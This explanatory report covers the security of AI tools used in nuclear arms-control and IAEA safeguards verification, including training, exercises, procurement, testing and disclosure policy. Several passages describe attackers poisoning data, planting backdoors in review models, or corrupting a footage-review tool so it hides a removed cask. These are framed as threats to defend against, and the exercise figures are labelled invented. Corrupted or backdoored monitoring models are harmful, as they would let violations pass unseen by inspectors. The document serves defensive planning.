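In 2010 and 2011, the United States and Britain rehearsed dismantling a nuclear warhead under an imaginary treaty. The Americans played a country called Tachonia and the British played Avalonia (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*). The two sides negotiated which instruments and seals to use, and Tachonia's monitors then came to verify the dismantling of an Avalonian warhead. The visit took place at a working British weapons facility in November 2011, after 18 months of preparation (US National Nuclear Security Administration, 2017). The warhead was a realistic mock-up containing real fissile material and simulated explosives.

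The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes Hauck and Russell's account of how the trouble began over equipment authentication, the monitors' checks on the devices. The monitors expected to run these checks without having to justify them, but the hosts expected an equal say, partly because a badly handled check could make a compliant country look noncompliant. The monitors found the hosts' requests for reasons "intrusive and controlling". After being rebuffed, the hosts began to doubt that the monitors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

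This kind of friction can arise without any tampering. Britain and the United States are close allies, and a 1958 agreement lets them share nuclear secrets. Two rivals arguing over a neural network that neither can fully explain would start from a much worse position. The exercise was a single case, so it shows that confidence can break down this way but not how often it would.

At a 2014 workshop, specialists from both countries discussed developing equipment jointly as a remedy, so that it meets both sides' requirements from the start. They were already trying this with a radiation detector for doorways. For an AI tool, a first step would be to agree before installation who may examine the model, what reasons each side must give the other, and who decides if they disagree.

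### What each group needs to learn

Inspectors need to know which events their tool skips, how to choose a random sample without the tool's help, and which changes to a room to ask about, even if they look harmless. They also need to know how to preserve the original files when something looks wrong, because restarting or updating a system can destroy the evidence. They don't need to know how to calculate an evasion attack.

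Analysts need practice in tracing a machine-written summary back to saved copies of its sources and checking whether those sources share an origin. It would also help them to write down what they would conclude without the AI result. If the remaining evidence does not support the finding, they need to examine the tool much more closely.

Negotiators need enough technical knowledge to avoid promising what engineers can't deliver. For example, they should know that a valid signature doesn't prove that a scene was genuine. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, point out that hosts and inspectors both benefit from methods that are easy to explain to decision-makers, facility managers and the public. They see unfamiliarity as an obstacle for zero-knowledge protocols, which would prove that an object is a warhead without revealing anything else about it.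 Unfamiliarity is also an obstacle for machine learning.

Cyber specialists may have to unlearn some habits that are good practice in an ordinary company. An engineer there who finds an intruder on a device often disconnects and wipes it. Doing that to a safeguards camera could break continuity of knowledge, which would help a host that wanted a gap in the record. The engineer has to learn to copy the evidence while the camera keeps recording, or to get an inspector to the site before switching the camera off.

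Managers decide whether to keep using a doubtful tool, so they need to know which findings depend on it. They also need to resist judging it by the hours it saves.

The IAEA has made a start by putting staff literacy in information technology, including AI, among its 17 top priorities for outside support. But "literacy" can mean learning to use a tool well without learning when to distrust it. Recovery from a massive cyberattack is also among the 17, while three other measures appear only on the longer list: quickly detecting breaches of unattended equipment, controlling access to data according to a person's role, and hiring people from the technology sector. The agency ranked these items partly by cost and urgency, so a lower place doesn't prove neglect.

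### An exercise with three possible answers

A joint exercise could use the method of Rocky Ridge, a US-UK measurement campaign in California in 2005. Specialists measured objects without knowing what they were. They then considered a set of declarations like those a treaty partner might make, and agreed whether the measurements were consistent with each declaration, inconsistent with it, or insufficient to judge it. They learned what the objects were only afterwards.

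Suppose 24 people spend three days on an imaginary spent fuel store. Three teams investigate separately, each with an inspector, an analyst, a negotiator, a machine-learning specialist, a network engineer and a manager. The other six people play the host. An AI tool has reviewed six months of footage and flagged nothing. The organisers have secretly drawn one of three explanations:

- The host complied and the tool works.
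- The host complied, but a software update has left the tool unable to recognise casks.
- The host removed a cask and corrupted the tool to hide it.

Each team can ask for evidence, such as the original signed frames, the access logs or a site visit, but every request uses up time. The organisers should tell even an innocent host to hold something back, such as a commercial contract, so that the teams don't learn to treat every refusal as a sign of guilt. When American staff gave scripted answers during a 2006 exercise at the Pantex weapons plant, the British visitors at first wondered whether they were talking to real staff.

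On the second day, the teams learn that the tool has failed to recognise a test picture of a cask. On the third, they learn that a separate neutron monitor has recorded an unusual reading. Before and after each piece of news, they write down how likely they think each explanation is. One reasonable set of answers would be:

| Explanation | At the start | After the failed test | After the neutron reading |
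|---|---|---|---|
| Host complied, tool works | 94% | 36% | 9% |
| Host complied, tool is broken | 5% | 58% | 15% |
| Host removed a cask and corrupted the tool | 1% | 6% | 75% |

All the numbers are invented. The figures are based on a 2% chance that the tool would fail the test if it worked, 60% if an update had broken it, and 30% if the host had corrupted it. The chance is lower for a corrupted tool than a broken one because a careful attacker would try to make it pass. They also use a 1% chance of an unusual neutron reading if the host complied and a 50% chance if a cask is missing. The table leaves out other possibilities, such as a real removal that a working tool missed.

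After the failed test, a malfunction is still about ten times as likely as an attack. If the team accuses the host on the second day, it will therefore probably be wrong, but it might miss a real violation if it only repairs the tool. The neutron monitor changes this assessment because it provides evidence that doesn't depend on the tool.

The teams should be allowed to answer "cannot tell" if they say what evidence would settle the question. They should also draft what they would tell the host and the inspectorate's governing board. "Malfunction" should include cases where a working instrument is used with the wrong assumptions. In the 2011 warhead exercise, one instrument's estimate of the minimum amount of plutonium depended heavily on assumptions about the object it was measuring.

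A recent project had a similar mix of people. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that an international group prepared a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection for AI that monitors nuclear plants in real time. The group was examining how new technology might affect the nuclear field rather than investigating a suspect result under time pressure.

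### What existing programmes teach

The IAEA's *2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme* (2026) will train up to nine people from developing countries for about eight months, to prepare them for work as inspectors or in their national nuclear organisations. They will study nuclear physics, radiation protection, reactor physics, radiochemistry, the operation of nuclear facilities and the fuel cycle, with an introduction to safeguards practice. The listed subjects don't include AI or computer security, although teachers could cover either under safeguards practice.

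COMPASS, another IAEA programme, helps the national authorities that account for nuclear material and deal with inspectors. After a pilot with seven countries, it began working with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana in January 2024. According to the IAEA, the programme delivered 16 activities that year, including a mock inspection at Bangladesh's Rooppur nuclear power plant. It assists in six areas: laws, accounting, trade controls, information systems, inspections and staffing. None is devoted to AI or computer security, although the programme does advise on information technology.

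COMPASS would be a good place to teach national authorities how to protect their records and report a suspected intrusion. Its courses should leave out the weaknesses of the IAEA's own review models, because the students work for the governments that the agency inspects.

The IAEA is addressing AI security more directly outside safeguards. *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies* (2025) describes a research project, approved in April 2025, that will develop training frameworks and tools for assessing AI systems. The project covers manipulated data and the protection of training data, both of which matter to inspectors. But it is meant for nuclear facilities and national security regimes, so it falls on the nuclear security side of the divide described earlier. The safeguards department could adapt the material with little effort by adding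 the case in which the facility's operator is the attacker.

The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) trains people who may negotiate future agreements. Mayhew and colleagues describe how its project on negotiating verification brought together 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers from every UN regional group for three days. The participants discussed how to balance confidence against intrusiveness and what negotiators should understand about verification technology, then took part in a tabletop exercise that simulated negotiations over how to verify nuclear warheads. This is useful preparation for the argument that divided Tachonia and Avalonia, but investigating a verification system that may have failed takes different skills from designing one.

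The Future Arms Control Experts fellowship, run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concentrates on history. *Negotiating Stability* (Cortino, 2025) describes how the first 20 fellows split into five groups, each of which studied one treaty and briefed the others alongside someone who had helped negotiate it. Cortino's group studied the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which had no verification provisions because the two sides couldn't agree on any. Cortino came away worried about AI in nuclear command systems, which is a separate problem from the security of inspectors' tools. This is one fellow's account, and others may have drawn different lessons.

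In November 2023, the US State Department released a report on AI, arms control and verification by the International Security Advisory Board, a group of outside experts that advises the department. According to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023), the report found that AI could improve early detection of hostile nuclear weapons programmes but would probably make chemical and biological weapons easier to develop. The board's recommendations included building up the department's staff capacity and working towards an agreed approach to detecting poisoned data.

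It is hard to tell how much of this the department has carried out. Its new Bureau of Emerging Threats may have added some of the expertise the board wanted, but nothing public links the bureau to the board's advice. No agreed approach to poisoned data has become public.

### Does training work?

Almost nobody has measured whether this kind of training works. The National Nuclear Security Administration's account of the US-UK exercises is somewhat encouraging. In the 2002 exercise, small disagreements between the teams at first grew into mistrust. In the 2006 exercise, the negotiations were professional and thorough, and the organisers thought both sides had learned a lot from the earlier one. But the 2006 exercise took place in a different country with experienced negotiators on both teams, so practice may not have caused the improvement.

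On the IAEA's *COMPASS* page, a Malaysian official calls the programme "a game changer" that helped the country find gaps in its safeguards, but this is a participant's opinion rather than a measured result. The IAEA checks each country's progress every quarter but was still planning how to evaluate the programme's long-term effects. The best related evidence is the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, in which a 30-minute lesson improved intelligence analysts' judgement of real photographs. Nobody has run a similar experiment with inspectors faced with a corrupted review tool.

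Team exercises are also hard to evaluate because they require many participants. If training raised the share of teams that reached the right answer from 40% to 60%, researchers would need about 94 trained teams and 94 untrained ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At six people per team, that is more than 1,100 people, about four times the IAEA's core group of inspectors.

It would be more practical to give individuals short case files, some before the training and others six months after it, and compare their results with those of colleagues still waiting for the course. The files should include plenty of innocent malfunctions. Otherwise, a course that only made people more suspicious would seem to have worked.

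### Rules for the inspectorate

Rules can protect an inspectorate even when its best-trained staff are away. The main options differ in cost and in who can adopt them.

| Rule | Who could adopt it | Main cost | Attacks it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner for AI security | Head of the inspectorate | One senior post | Those that fall between departments, such as false labels and staged scenes |
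| Procurement conditions | Inspectorate, donor governments | Slower purchases, fewer suppliers | Backdoors and malware from suppliers |
| Testers separate from developers | Inspectorate and a second laboratory | A second team and staged test cases | Evasion, poisoning |
| Access logs | Inspectorate | Staff to read them | Insiders, stolen passwords |
| Incident reporting | Inspectorate, suppliers, hosts | Investigators' time, embarrassment | Attacks repeated at several sites |
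| A procedure for suspect data | Inspectorate | Repeat reviews and visits | Poisoning, replay, altered files |
| Security terms in agreements | Governments | Negotiating time and concessions | Tampering with devices, interrupted data |

Appointing someone to be responsible for the security of AI tools should come first, because the other rules need somebody to enforce them. Experts at the IAEA's 2025 workshop advised the agency to deal with AI risks within its broader security framework, so this person could work in an existing office. But they would also have to cover attacks that involve no break-in, and they would need the power to suspend a tool even if a department relied on it. The post might pay about as much as an inspector's.

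Procurement conditions could require a supplier to list the models and software libraries it used, keep records of the training data, allow independent tests, report any breach, and give notice before changing a model. Component lists get long; VCDNP's director, Elena Sokova, has noted that nuclear facilities rely on thousands of components (VCDNP, 2025). Governments also give the IAEA many of its tools and experts free of charge. A rule that applied only to purchases would miss a donated model, so the same conditions should cover gifts.

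The agency could separate testers from developers by asking a laboratory in one country to attack a tool built in another. The European Commission and 23 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, already have support programmes for safeguards. Testing a tool in another country would make it harder to accuse one government of rigging it, but the testing laboratory would learn the tool's weaknesses and might tell its own government. Testing at the agency's premises and keeping all the results there would reduce this risk.

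Access logs are easy to create, but they help only if someone reads them. They should record who changed a label, replaced a model or adjusted a threshold, and who opened sensitive files, such as the questions inspectors planned to ask in Iran. An administrator might be able to delete the entries, so a second office should hold a copy.

A procedure for suspect data would require staff to keep the original files, stop training models on them, identify every finding that depended on them, and review the footage again by another method. The second review can take considerable time. In the Joint Research Centre's example, the tool set aside 689 events in six months. If each took two minutes to check, repeating the review would take about 23 hours for that site and about 1,840 hours for 20 such sites over two years, roughly a working year for one person. Someone other than the tool's owner should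 decide whether an earlier conclusion still stands, because the owner may be reluctant to admit a failure.

Security terms in an agreement could forbid interference with monitoring data, set a deadline for restoring a lost connection, and let both sides examine a suspect device together. Mayhew and colleagues explain that arms control inspection protocols usually ban whatever they do not explicitly allow. If such a protocol specified a device's software, even an urgent repair might be a breach. The terms should therefore include a quick way to approve security updates and replace a broken signature algorithm.

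### Whether to disclose a compromise

Suppose testers find a backdoor in a model that an inspectorate uses at 20 sites. If the inspectorate announces it immediately, a host planning a violation learns that the tool is unreliable before anyone has fixed it. If the inspectorate stays silent, it issues conclusions that rest partly on a tool it knows is unreliable, and a later leak could do lasting damage to its reputation.

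A sensible compromise would be for the inspectorate to keep the details secret for a limited time but replace the lost protection at once. On the first day, it would stop accepting the tool's clean results and start manual reviews and extra visits. It would then inform its governing board in confidence. After the repair, or after a fixed period such as 90 days, it would announce what had happened and which conclusions it had rechecked. If the backdoor had already existed for two years, a 30-day delay would lengthen the exposure by only 4%. But the delay would be hard to defend at sites where inspectors had no other way to check.

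Even a confidential briefing is risky because the 35 governments on the IAEA's board may include the one under suspicion or an ally. In the first briefing, the agency could therefore say that a tool is out of service without explaining how to exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar when they announced cryptographic weaknesses but withheld their methods.

Stolen data should be handled under a different rule. If an intruder has copied footage from a host's facility, the host needs to know quickly because it may have to protect the site. The inspectorate can tell the host about the theft without revealing a weakness in the review model.

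If the inspectorate suspects the host itself, it could follow Mayhew and colleagues' recommendation to raise concerns early and, where possible, in confidence, because governments find it much harder to change position once a dispute is public. They draw this lesson from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations and their joint commission failed to settle the matter. An inspectorate might also use confidentiality to hide its own mistakes, but a deadline fixed in advance and an outside auditor would make that more difficult.

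### How a small agency pays

An inspectorate can take some of these measures at little cost by using its existing staff to name an owner, keep logs, list the components its checks share and review randomly selected events, although this takes time from their other work. Independent testing and repeated exercises cost more. Training is fairly cheap by comparison. Stipends for all nine IAEA trainees in 2027 will total about €156,000, excluding travel, insurance and teaching.

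The IAEA depends on voluntary contributions for much of this work. Nine governments had given money to the current round of COMPASS by the time of its first progress brief, and the agency said the programme needed more contributions to survive. Donors can stop paying, or may prefer to fund a new AI tool that carries their name rather than routine testing. The agency could require every donated tool to come with money for independent tests and several years of maintenance.

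To make its funding more predictable, the agency is considering a fund that would accept money, services or equipment from private companies. This could give it access to expertise it can't afford, but a company that donates a model shouldn't also choose or pay the people who test it. The IAEA, the OPCW and the test-ban organisation could also share a test team. They monitor different things, but all need people who can examine a model and its supply chain.

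Governments may be less willing to pay for security rules that add to the burden of a treaty. According to Mayhew and colleagues, cost was the main reason the United States and Russia didn't extend the 1991 START treaty in 2009 and instead negotiated New START, which had less demanding verification. Negotiators looking for savings could easily cut a testing programme, since its benefits are invisible unless something goes wrong.

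### Whether hosts will accept rivals' rules

In a treaty between two nuclear powers, each side is both host and inspector. A government that demands the right to search the other side's model for hidden behaviour has to allow the same search of its own, which discourages extreme demands. IAEA safeguards are less equal, because most of the countries under full inspection have no nuclear weapons, while several of the tools come from laboratories that design such weapons. A country without nuclear weapons may see a security rule drafted in Washington as one more way for a nuclear power to watch it.

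Joint development could make the rules more acceptable, as the British and American specialists hoped it would for their detector. Each side could contribute some of the test cases for an AI tool, watch the tests and keep a digital fingerprint of the approved version. Britain and the United States could be unusually open with each other because of their 1958 agreement, but rivals would have to begin with unclassified models and mock-ups.

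The agreed approach to poisoned data that the US advisory board recommended would raise the dilemma of openness described earlier. A government that had accepted a test for poisoning in advance would find it harder to reject the result, but it would also know which test any data it poisoned had to pass. The parties could agree on the general method and the standard of proof, and let the inspectorate choose the specific checks in secret.

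The IAEA may find this easier because it can develop rules with many countries at once. Research organisations from all its member states could apply to join its project on AI security, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*. A host country would find it harder to dismiss a standard that its own scientists had helped write. But a government that wants to obstruct inspectors can still find other grounds. Iran, for example, has turned inspectors away without objecting to any algorithm.
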